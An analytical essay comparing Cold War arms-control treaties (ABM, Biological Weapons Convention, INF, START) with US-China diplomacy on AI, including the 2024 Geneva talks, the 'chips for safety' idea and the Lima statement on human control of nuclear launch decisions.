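Shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet in 2026, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* used this history to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign no agreements. It argued that an agreement governments can't verify binds only the side that honours it. The Soviet Union secretly built up its biological weapons while others complied. Japan left the naval treaties openly in the 1930s, after the other members had designed their fleets around limits it no longer accepted. The institute thinks AI carries both risks. Outsiders can't tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules, and AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage to measure. The institute instead recommends continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and channels for managing crises.

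The Biological Weapons Convention supports this less than it seems to. The United States had given up its own weapons more than two years before the treaty, without asking for anything in return, so signing meant giving up little that it still wanted. The one-sided restraint began with a voluntary act of the kind the R Street Institute prefers to a treaty. A voluntary norm that nobody can check also restrains only the side that chooses to honour it.

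The ABM Treaty is a better guide to when signing makes sense. It formally limited the same two rivals, and when one cheated, the other could see it. The institute's warning therefore applies more strongly to limits on AI research than to limits on very large data centres, which are easier to monitor. The institute's point about Japan is harder to answer, because even a well-monitored treaty can leave a country badly prepared when its rival withdraws. A notice period helps only if the other members use it to catch up.

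### The same leaders, two results

Some Soviet scientists changed their minds about missile defence years before their government changed its policy. It is less clear why Soviet leaders came to accept the ABM Treaty, but by 1970 their missile force had grown and their plans for defending Moscow had shrunk. Either change would have made limits more attractive to them, even if their ideas about stability had stayed the same. The order of events in Washington is clearer. Congress refused to fund a large system, and Laird then came to favour a strict limit, though he still thought defences were an American strength.

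Another American president would probably have signed. Johnson had wanted the same treaty, and his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, who narrowly lost to Nixon in 1968, would very likely have wanted it too. Humphrey might have tried for a complete ban, but he would have lacked a hawk's advantage in winning over the Senate. A change of leader can't explain why the Soviet Union refused in 1967 but signed in 1972, because Brezhnev and Kosygin were in power both times.

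Humphrey would probably have signed the Biological Weapons Convention as well, but he might not have renounced the weapons first and unconditionally. Nixon's decision to do so is the best evidence in this case for a president's personal influence. The Soviet programme depended less on one man, since it continued under Brezhnev's three successors, including Mikhail Gorbachev, although historians disagree about how much Gorbachev knew.

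The terms of both treaties reflect what governments could monitor and were willing to give up. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences to a level that Congress would fund, and it covered launchers and radars large enough for satellites to count. The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons entirely but had no system for verifying compliance. The United States could accept this because it had already ended its weapons program, and the Soviet Union could accept it because it could continue its own program despite the ban.

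Brezhnev's government largely kept the missile defence treaty and broke the biological weapons treaty, so its general attitude to treaties or to the United States can't explain the difference. Monitoring is the obvious possible explanation, but the temptation to cheat differed too. Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that missile defences would work, and at the same time their biologists were offering them new weapons. Two treaties are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

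## Reagan, Gorbachev and the missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, looks much more like the work of individuals than the two treaties of 1972, which are hard to trace to a leader's change of mind. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" four years earlier, yet he joined its leader in abolishing an entire class of missiles. People who believe that leaders matter cite the INF Treaty more often than any other arms agreement, so it needs the closest scrutiny.

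### From the zero option to the treaty

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach the capitals of Western Europe. The NATO allies responded in December 1979 by offering talks and threatening to deploy new American missiles in Europe if the talks failed. These were the Pershing II, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes, and a cruise missile that flew low to avoid radar. On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel both if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and similar missiles, a proposal known as the zero option.

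American officials later disagreed about whether the offer was serious. Wittner, in *Boston Review*, quotes an arms control official who said the administration wanted the talks to fail. The Soviet Union would have had to give up 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy missiles that the United States had not yet built. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, think Reagan meant the offer sincerely but the Pentagon saw it as public relations. Moscow rejected the offer as one-sided.

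Relations reached their lowest point in 1983. In March Reagan made his "evil empire" speech and, two weeks later, announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles from space. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In October Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In early November the NATO allies held Able Archer, an exercise that included simulated nuclear strikes, and the KGB warned the Kremlin that it might be cover for a real attack. Later that month, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

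The two governments agreed to resume negotiations in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power. He and Reagan met in Geneva that November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded that April. In October he and Reagan met again in Reykjavik, where they nearly agreed to enormous cuts. Gorbachev had insisted on settling missiles and missile defence together. On 26 February 1987 he and the Politburo decided to separate the two issues, and he and Reagan signed the treaty within ten months.

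The treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, estimates that about 2,700 were destroyed. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 and the United States 846. Inspectors could visit missile bases at short notice, and each country could keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a longer-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so the Americans used X-rays to tell the two apart. In 1963 Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspections a year.

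### Reagan's fear of nuclear war

Reagan was afraid of nuclear war long before he met Gorbachev. In 1979 he visited the American air defence headquarters, inside a mountain in Colorado. The commander admitted that a single large Soviet missile could destroy it, and that he could give an American city only ten to fifteen minutes' warning. As president, Reagan learned that he might have six minutes to decide whether to retaliate. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (Leffler, 2018) describes a meeting at which Reagan told his advisers that the Bible's account of Armageddon was a reason to get rid of nuclear weapons. In terms of the race game, his danger estimate was already high when he took office.

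The events of 1983 probably didn't cause Reagan to seek arms reductions. In *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, Granieri disputes an influential account that the Able Archer exercise and the approaching election led Reagan to reverse his policy. In spring 1981, while recovering from an assassination attempt, Reagan wrote to Leonid Brezhnev hoping for a "meaningful and constructive dialogue". He proposed the zero option two years before the exercise. Granieri argues that Reagan always saw the military build-up as preparation for negotiating reductions. If so, his fear of nuclear war cannot explain why agreement came in 1987 and not in 1982.

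Reagan's view of his rivals changed. After three years in office, he wrote that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. He asked foreign ambassadors how things looked from Moscow. He told his advisers that the Soviets would probably not believe SDI was purely defensive, and that no agreement should make Gorbachev look as if he had given up everything. Robert Wright calls this kind of understanding cognitive empathy. Leffler thinks Reagan's empathy reassured Gorbachev that he could safely cut his forces and reform his country, and he calls Reagan a "minor, yet indispensable partner" in ending the Cold War.

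But Reagan's opinion of the Soviet system improved more slowly. In May 1987 he privately told the conservative editor William F. Buckley that he still believed he was dealing with an evil empire. Reagan may have been telling an old friend what Buckley wanted to hear, but he didn't take back the phrase in public until 31 May 1988, four days after the Senate approved the treaty. He seems to have been able to sign without thinking well of the other side, as long as inspectors could check what it did.

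### Gorbachev, the button and Chernobyl

Earlier Soviet leaders knew their nuclear weapons well and were proud of them. They remembered the German invasion of 1941 and were determined never to be caught unprepared again. Gorbachev had made his career in an agricultural region, and Zubok argues in Boston Review that his inexperience with nuclear weapons made it easier for him to question the arms race.

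Gorbachev later recalled that some of the reformers he assigned to nuclear matters came to him in shock. They had already known the figures, but signing documents about the weapons affected them differently. He also described a drill in which he refused to order retaliation as simulated missiles approached the Soviet Union, saying he would not press the button "even for training purposes".

Chernobyl released more than 400 times as much radioactive material as the Hiroshima bomb. "Just a puff and we can all feel what nuclear war would be like", Gorbachev told the Politburo. Zubok thinks the accident led Soviet leaders to see disarmament as a moral duty, whereas they had previously treated it mainly as a way to improve relations with the West. The accident also embarrassed the Soviet government, which had kept silent while Swedish monitors reported the radiation.

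Gorbachev told the stories about the briefings and the drill after he had lost power, and they make him look good. Chernobyl also can't have given him the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons, because he had proposed it three months earlier. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko had devised the plan. They reasoned that the United States needed nuclear weapons for its aims around the world more than the Soviet Union did. A Soviet official could therefore favour abolition without being horrified by nuclear war.

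The change in Soviet policy on inspections is better evidence of Chernobyl's influence. Within months of the accident, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces for the first time. It also let an American environmental group set up seismic stations around its test site in Kazakhstan, according to von Hippel. Earlier Soviet leaders had resisted this kind of access, which a missile treaty would require.

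### Personal impressions and costly signals

Political scientists disagree about how the two governments came to trust each other enough to sign. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn how governments judge an adversary's intentions. Her cases are the Carter administration, Reagan's second term and Britain before the Second World War. She found that leaders often relied on vivid personal impressions, even when the adversary could create them without giving anything up. Intelligence agencies, which spend much of their time counting an adversary's weapons, tended to infer its intentions from them.

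In a *Q&A* with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Yarhi-Milo gives the example of Reagan, who disregarded American intelligence reports indicating that Gorbachev was not genuinely interested in cooperation. At Geneva, Reagan's private talks with Gorbachev ran over time, and that evening he told his chief of staff, "You could almost get to like the guy". His impression turned out to be more accurate than the reports. But Yarhi-Milo does not assess whether the people she studied were right, and her British case covers the years in which Neville Chamberlain wrongly decided that Hitler would keep his word.

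Gorbachev's impressions of Reagan were less favourable. After Geneva he told a small circle that Reagan would make a good neighbour at a country house but was a dismal political partner. After Reykjavik he told the Politburo that Reagan appeared to be a liar. He also spoke of a spark of trust between them, and may have held each view at different times. Their joint statement in Geneva that nobody could win a nuclear war also caused a misunderstanding. Reagan's adviser on negotiations took Gorbachev's signature as a major reversal of Soviet policy, but Zubok writes that the Politburo had agreed on this point since the 1970s.

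The political scientist Andrew Kydd gives more weight to actions than to impressions. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he interprets Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals that the Soviet Union was not expansionist. They included the treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the cut of 500,000 soldiers that Gorbachev announced in December 1988. The last two were larger concessions but came after the treaty, so Kydd's argument explains the end of the Cold War better than it explains why Reagan signed in 1987.

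It is also unclear how much the Soviets gave up by signing the treaty. General Lee Denson, who led the Pentagon's arms control staff, recalls in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How the US and Soviet Union Pulled Back from the Brink* that it was militarily a bad deal for the United States. He says the Soviets were delighted to give up the inaccurate SS-20 in return for the removal of American weapons that could destroy bunkers in Moscow. If he is right, a hostile Soviet leader might have signed too. Henry Kissinger similarly feared that the treaty would leave Central Europe at the mercy of larger Soviet armies.

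Gorbachev's decision on another missile, the SS-23, is a clearer case of a concession that required sacrifice, and it shows that such a concession can still do little to reassure the other side. The Soviet Union had tested the missile only to 450 kilometres, which put it outside the talks, but in April 1987 Gorbachev agreed to destroy it. His generals were shocked. The Americans accepted the concession without comment, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, left it out of his memoirs.

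Members of Reagan's cabinet drew opposite conclusions from the same Soviet behaviour. Shultz saw an opportunity, while Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, never trusted Gorbachev and thought each concession was a reason to press for more. It therefore mattered which view the president held. When hawks called the January 1986 plan a "publicity stunt", as reactive devaluation would predict, Reagan told them to reply that the United States shared its overall goals.

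### Why two willing leaders failed at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev both feared nuclear war and wanted deep cuts. In Reykjavik, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe. In return he wanted the United States to keep to the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to confine research on space weapons to laboratories. By the second morning the two men had settled most of the medium-range question. That afternoon they discussed eliminating either ballistic missiles or all nuclear weapons, though the American minutes are unclear about which. They left without an agreement because Reagan would not accept the restriction to laboratories.

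The word mattered because deep cuts make a rival's defences more dangerous. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two countries each have 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack would destroy 80% of the victim's, and defences could stop 150 warheads.

| Warheads on each side | Survive a surprise attack | Get through the defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| 500 | 100 | None |

After the cuts, the country with defences could in theory attack without fear of retaliation. Gorbachev's briefing papers similarly warned that cuts without limits on SDI would help the United States gain a decisive military advantage. Reagan thought that defences would make a world without nuclear weapons safer, and he offered to share the technology. Gorbachev didn't believe him and pointed out that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

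In the race game, both players know which choice counts as restraint, but Reagan and Gorbachev disagreed about missile defence. Reagan thought it was part of restraint and Gorbachev thought it was another way of racing, so their shared fear of nuclear war did not settle the dispute. Washington and Beijing could have the same argument about AI that finds flaws in software. One government might build it to protect its own networks, but the other would see it as a tool for breaking into other countries' networks.

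Both leaders also had domestic audiences in mind. Gorbachev said that people at home would call him a fool if he made deep cuts while the Americans put weapons in space. Reagan said that the far right was already "kicking his brains out". During a break on the second afternoon, Shultz and two arms control advisers wanted to compromise with Gorbachev on testing, but two other officials refused. Reagan could have overruled them, but he believed in SDI himself. Gorbachev's tactics also contributed to the summit's failure. Zubok thinks that it would have succeeded if Gorbachev had asked only for a treaty on medium-range missiles.

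The gap narrowed within three weeks, but the Americans never learned how much. On 30 October the Politburo secretly decided to accept SDI tests anywhere except in space, and to reveal this only after the White House had explained what it meant by a laboratory. A Soviet official hinted that Moscow had some flexibility, and Shultz wanted negotiators to discuss exactly which tests the ABM Treaty allowed. Weinberger and the Pentagon blocked the discussion, so the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, never disclosed the concession.

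A larger deal might not have survived anyway. Denson recalls that the Pentagon began trying to reverse the tentative agreement as soon as it heard about it. He gets some dates wrong, but Hunt and Reynolds confirm that the Joint Chiefs objected. The Chiefs warned that abolishing ballistic missiles would require a huge increase in spending on conventional forces. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, flew to see Reagan in November and obtained a joint statement supporting nuclear deterrence.

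### Soviet decline and the new thinkers

Gorbachev's decision to separate the missile talks from SDI had little to do with any new trust in Reagan. In a memo of 25 February 1987, his adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev argued that keeping them in one package "only ties our hands". The Democrats had won control of the Senate and were likely to cut money for SDI. Reagan was also in trouble because members of his administration had sold weapons to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

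Soviet leaders had also become less worried about SDI. Their scientists had calculated that countermeasures would cost about a tenth as much as the American programme. That February the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, told a conference in Moscow that space defences would be as easy to get around as France's Maginot Line. According to Wittner, Gorbachev told the Politburo that separating the talks would respond to world opinion. Wittner gives much of the credit for the treaty to the antinuclear movement, which had also influenced Congress and the European allies.

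In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that changes in how the world economy produced goods put much more pressure on Soviet foreign policy than scholars had recognised. In their view, new ideas followed from this pressure and so do not explain the Soviet retreat. Hunt and Reynolds estimate that the military consumed 20 or 30% of Soviet national output. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned his advisers that the country would lose another arms race because it was already "at the limit of our capabilities".

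English replies in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth favour material causes and neglect the reformers known as the new thinkers. Brooks and Wohlforth answer him in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*. They disagree with English partly over whether Soviet leaders had a hard-line alternative to retreat. The leader's ideas mattered a great deal if the Soviet Union could have kept its forces and tolerated low living standards for another decade, but if economic decline left only one sensible policy, a different leader would have arrived at it too.

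The evidence is mixed on whether strategic incentives explain the missile treaty. The Soviet Union agreed to reopen talks under Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's ailing predecessor. Zubok finds no opposition to arms talks in the Politburo in 1985, and even members who later resisted reform supported disarmament. This suggests that any Soviet leader would have wanted some agreement. But Zubok dates serious budget pressure to the end of 1988, a year after the treaty, and he thinks Gorbachev's reform programme was much more decisive. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo to leave defence spending alone. The treaty also covered only about 5% of the superpowers' nuclear stocks, so it could not have saved much money.

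Economic weakness can therefore explain why Moscow wanted calmer relations with Washington, but not why Gorbachev accepted such unequal cuts. Leffler adds that the Soviet economy had been weak, and the American military strong, at other times in the Cold War without a similar result.

### The weapons that the Americans kept

The same two leaders also wanted to cut the long-range weapons that could destroy each other's countries, but they never finished the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, gives a structural account of those talks, arguing that the United States used them to pursue an advantage while describing its proposals as steps towards stability.

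By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviet Union kept 75% of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in silos whose positions the United States knew. The United States kept 24% on land and 50% on submarines, which were hard to find. American missiles were also becoming accurate enough to destroy silos. American negotiators called the heavy Soviet land-based missiles destabilising and pressed for cuts in them, but played down the threat from their own new weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on high-technology weapons on both sides.

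Like Granieri, *Negotiating Primacy* finds continuity in Reagan's policy, but it emphasises his administration's competition with the Soviet Union rather than his hatred of nuclear weapons. Both accounts may be right, since a president who hated nuclear weapons could lead a government that tried to keep its best ones. Granieri and Leffler rely heavily on what Reagan said and believed, while *Negotiating Primacy* examines what American negotiators asked for.

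Reagan and Gorbachev were on first-name terms by their third summit, in December 1987, but they still had no START agreement to sign when they met in Moscow the following May. The US Navy refused to give up its sea-launched cruise missiles, and the Soviet military resisted further concessions after the unequal cuts of 1987. Gorbachev signed START with Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, in July 1991. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads but left out the Navy's missiles, which were covered only by an unverified American promise. Baglione (1997), in *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions*, argues that neither Soviet weakness nor domestic politics alone explains the final agreement and gives leaders a principal role. Even so, good relations between Reagan and Gorbachev had not been enough to make the United States give up its advantage in sea-launched cruise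 missiles.

### A different leader in Moscow or Washington

George Breslauer and Richard Ned Lebow addressed Jervis's problem in a 2004 thought experiment on leadership and the end of the Cold War, which considered what might have happened under a different Soviet leader from 1985 or a different American president. Both changes are easy to imagine. The Politburo could have chosen Viktor Grishin, who ran the party in Moscow, or Grigory Romanov, who supervised the defence industry, instead of Gorbachev. In March 1981 a gunman's bullet missed Reagan's heart by 25 millimetres, according to Mueller (2015), in *At Cold War's End*. If it had killed him, Vice President Bush would have become president.

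Grishin or Romanov would probably have continued the talks and might have accepted equal limits on medium-range missiles. But the Soviet military regarded nuclear parity with the United States as essential, so a more conventional leader would probably have kept some SS-20s and insisted on counting British and French missiles. Gorbachev dropped that demand in 1986 without consulting his generals. He was also lucky that a West German teenager landed a light aircraft in Red Square in May 1987. He used the embarrassment to remove about 150 officers, including the defence minister. A more cautious leader might not have used the incident to overcome resistance to disarmament.

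The choice of American president probably mattered less by 1987. Gorbachev was accepting an American proposal, and Shultz thought abandoning it would be "political dynamite". Reagan also needed a success to help him recover from the Iran scandal. Bush would have found the offer hard to refuse, and so would Walter Mondale, the Democrat Reagan defeated in 1984.

However, another president might never have made the proposal. Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, thought in 1981 that zero missiles was unrealistic and wanted to aim for the lowest possible number. Leffler also doubts that a Democrat could have won the same support for engaging with Gorbachev. Some conservatives compared even Reagan to Chamberlain, but the Senate approved his treaty by 93 votes to 5. Mondale would probably have had to offer more in return for Republican votes.

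Reagan's convictions helped to produce the INF Treaty, but they may also have prevented a larger one. Mondale had campaigned against SDI, and as president he might have accepted the limits on it that Reagan refused at Reykjavik. The two countries could then have agreed to halve their long-range forces several years before START. However, Gorbachev might have offered less to a president who was not threatening to build space defences, and the Pentagon would still have objected.

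Mueller concludes from his counterfactuals that Reagan, Shultz, Gorbachev and Bush all influenced how the Cold War ended, though within limits set by circumstances. For the INF Treaty, Gorbachev seems the hardest of the four to replace. Soviet economic problems and the American missiles in Europe came before him, but they had not produced an agreement by the time he took power in March 1985. Soviet policy on inspections and unequal cuts changed a great deal over the next two years, even though the balance of power changed little. Vaynman's theory that a change of leader can create an opening fits the start of this process, because Reagan invited Gorbachev to a summit before he knew much about him, but it does not explain the size of Gorbachev's concessions.

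### What the terms depended on

The treaty's terms fit the structural explanation. As with missile defences, a complete ban was easier to monitor than a limit. The ban also covered weapons that both governments could do without, and it did not restrict SDI or missiles at sea.

The inspections are harder to attribute to circumstances alone. In April 1987 Gorbachev described an inspection system that went further than the Americans were willing to go in return. Hunt and Reynolds explain that he no longer thought the precise size of the Soviet arsenal was decisive, whereas leaders who remembered 1941 had closely guarded that information. The transparency-security trade-off therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, because the same inspection seems more dangerous to a leader who expects an attack.

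Gorbachev also had less to hide than Khrushchev, who had feared that inspectors would discover how weak his forces were. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and could retaliate against almost any attack. That made openness safer for any Soviet leader, although Gorbachev's immediate predecessors had not chosen it.

The treaty outlasted both men's time in office by more than 27 years. The United States withdrew in 2019 after Russia tested a cruise missile with a banned range. According to von Hippel, the Trump administration also withdrew because it was eager to match the land-based missiles that China had aimed at American bases and allies in East Asia. China was free to build them because it had never joined the treaty.

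## The United States and China in 2024: the Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had a mixed record on AI in 2024, much as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on medium-range missiles but not on long-range ones. In May, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI's dangers and achieved almost nothing. In November, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

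### Two delegations with different agendas

Biden and Xi had agreed at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, to hold the Geneva talks. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

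Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports. The contrast is broadly right but slightly oversimplified. Yang brought officials from China's science ministry and internet regulator, while Chhabra and Center were policy officials who specialised in technology. The clearer difference was that Yang's job was to handle relations with the United States. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* explains that Communist Party leaders consider international talks on AI too important to leave to technical experts.

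The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks, such as an advanced system escaping human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed these worries as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But American officials had ruled that subject out before the meeting, stressing that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation (*US, China to discuss AI risks*, BusinessLive, 2024). They also told Han not to expect a joint statement (*Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, 2024).

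Each government then published its own account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese, in a translation by Geopolitechs, said they had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead the global governance of AI.

### Why Geneva failed

In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center blamed the Chinese, saying that the American side took the presidents' instructions seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". His account deserves weight because he attended the talks, but it resembles attribution error, because the Americans were also protecting an advantage when they refused to discuss chips.

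Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. This reaction resembles reactive devaluation, though Sullivan had given them some reason for suspicion in 2022, when he called for the largest possible American lead in chips.

The two sides also seem to have judged the danger differently. Sullivan thought the Chinese were less convinced than the Americans that AI would soon match human abilities, and so found talk of losing control of it abstract. Project Syndicate similarly reports that many Chinese experts saw the risks as distant, while export controls were already hurting China's AI industry. A government that believed this would have little reason to set aside its commercial complaints to discuss extreme risks.

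Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in advanced AI as they claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China had not chosen to fall behind. If he is right, Chinese officials may have played down the danger because admitting it would have strengthened the American case for limits. Nearly everyone who has described the meeting in detail is American, so it is hard to tell whether the Chinese officials were unaware of the danger or deliberately playing it down.

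Ryan Hass, a former White House official who worked on China, offers a simpler explanation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the talks "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations because diplomats had not prepared properly. China-US Focus (2024) reports that the meeting followed months of preparation, but officials can spend months on arrangements without settling an agenda. Better preparation would have revealed the disagreement over chips earlier, but it could have resolved that disagreement only if one government had been willing to give way.

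### Chips for safety

One way to combine the two agendas was an exchange that Singer calls "chips for safety". The United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Chips were what Beijing most wanted from Washington, so it might have accepted limits in return for them even if it did not share American fears of extreme risks.

Washington rejected the idea in 2024, and Singer thinks it should do so again. Sullivan explained the controls in a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He said the most advanced chips can help a country build better weapons and gather better intelligence, and he saw no reason to supply them to a serious competitor. He thought selling them only for civilian use would not work because Chinese technology companies have close ties to the military and nobody could enforce the restriction.

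The United States would also have struggled to check what it received in return. In *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, an essay in Mint, Sullivan wrote that it is much harder to count algorithms than missiles. Chips also keep working for years after delivery, while China could have dropped its safety measures at any time. The exchange therefore had the same defect that each side saw in the other's plan in 1946. It is also unclear what the United States would have gained. If Chinese leaders feared extreme risks, they would already have had reasons to test models carefully, and if they didn't, they might have adopted the tests only on paper.

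Concern about extreme risks was not decisive in Washington either. Sullivan said in the same interview that he took the existential dangers of AI seriously but found them "too imponderable" to be his main focus. He wanted to begin with more concrete threats, such as cyberattacks. A president or adviser who rated the danger much higher might have been more willing to make concessions in return for Chinese restraint, though verifying that restraint would still have been a problem.

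### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words. Neither sentence mentions AI, but both are in paragraphs about it. Both texts add that the two countries should be prudent and responsible in developing military AI.

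China's complaint about American technology restrictions had dominated the Geneva meeting. Xi raised it again in Lima, and Biden defended the restrictions. But the Chinese ministry's account put Xi's objections in a separate part, on differences between the two countries, and listed the nuclear sentence among their "common understandings".

The nuclear commitment was easier to accept because neither government wanted to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose a country values the faster retaliation AI would allow at 1 and an accidental nuclear war at −100. Handing over the decision would make sense only if it raised the chance of such a war by less than one percentage point. A leader who thinks the added risk is larger will keep humans in charge even if the rival does not. The situation is then neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, and the leader's expectations about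 the rival hardly matter.

For the same reason, the statement needed no monitoring. Checking it would have required inspectors to examine each country's most secret computer systems, which neither would have allowed.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already favoured for its own reasons. The American policy did predate the announcement. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the Biden administration had included an explicit prohibition in a national security memo the month before.

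Sullivan disputes that the agreement was easy to reach. He writes in Mint that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies and China would be departing from Russia's position by agreeing. He had a reason to stress the difficulty because he was describing his own achievement, but GZERO Media also reports that China resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months. Beijing seems to have made a diplomatic concession by agreeing, although it gave up nothing militarily.

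If the negotiations over the nuclear statement took more than a year, they had already begun when the Geneva talks failed. The Americans could therefore have been making progress on the statement while making none on AI risks in general.

### Did unofficial talks prepare the way?

A different explanation for the Lima statement is that years of conversation had changed what the two governments were willing to say. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, describe the first three rounds, which they helped to lead. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen is a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. The first round was in Beijing, the second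 was in Munich in February 2020, and the third was online because of the pandemic.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private organisations, paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* reports that the participants compiled parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreed to emphasise human control over nuclear decisions. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

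David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says in Brookings' podcast that serving officials rarely have time to discuss one problem for a hundred hours. He explains that outside experts can use such meetings to look for policies that both countries might accept, and either government can disown the results.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits this dialogue with laying the groundwork for Lima. The claim is plausible, because the experts had agreed on much the same principle before the presidents endorsed it, and several of them had inside knowledge of the governments. But Brookings is judging its own work, and nobody has traced Xi's decision to the experts' meetings. Historians have the same difficulty tracing the influence of the scientists who discussed missile defence during the Cold War.

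The dialogue had also been running for more than four years when the official talks in Geneva failed. Its supporters could reply that the experts had already found common ground on nuclear weapons, whereas the officials in Geneva had no such preparation on losing control of AI. Unofficial talks would then be useful for finding the wording of an agreement, but only on subjects where the governments' interests overlapped.

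China's change of position is better evidence that somebody persuaded Beijing. In September 2024, China declined to endorse a document from an international summit in Seoul that included similar language on nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan why Beijing had changed its mind since the summit, and he said he couldn't speak for the Chinese. But China may have objected to something else in the Seoul document, which covered much more than nuclear weapons, or it may have preferred to make the commitment directly with the United States.

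Sullivan gave some credit to the relationship between the two presidents, who had known each other for more than ten years, and said it helped that they were candid with each other. But they had met on similar terms at Woodside, where they authorised the Geneva talks and did not agree on the nuclear statement. Their familiarity may have helped them agree in Lima, but it can't explain why they succeeded there after failing at Woodside.

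### What the statement left alone

When reporters in Lima asked how soon a government might give AI control of nuclear weapons, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk. He described the nuclear statement as a starting point for work on nuclear and AI dangers. No public evidence shows that either government changed a weapon, procedure or plan because of it.

The wording is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The presidents mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Los Angeles Times writes that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the systems that warn of an attack and pass on orders. Under the presidents' wording, AI could still analyse radar data, recommend targets or alert a president to incoming missiles.

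Brookings describes an incident in September 1983, when Soviet sensors mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false because a real attack would have been much larger. Human control worked in this case because Petrov doubted the sensors. An officer who trusted an AI warning system more than Petrov trusted his sensors could follow the wording of the Lima statement and still start a war by mistake.

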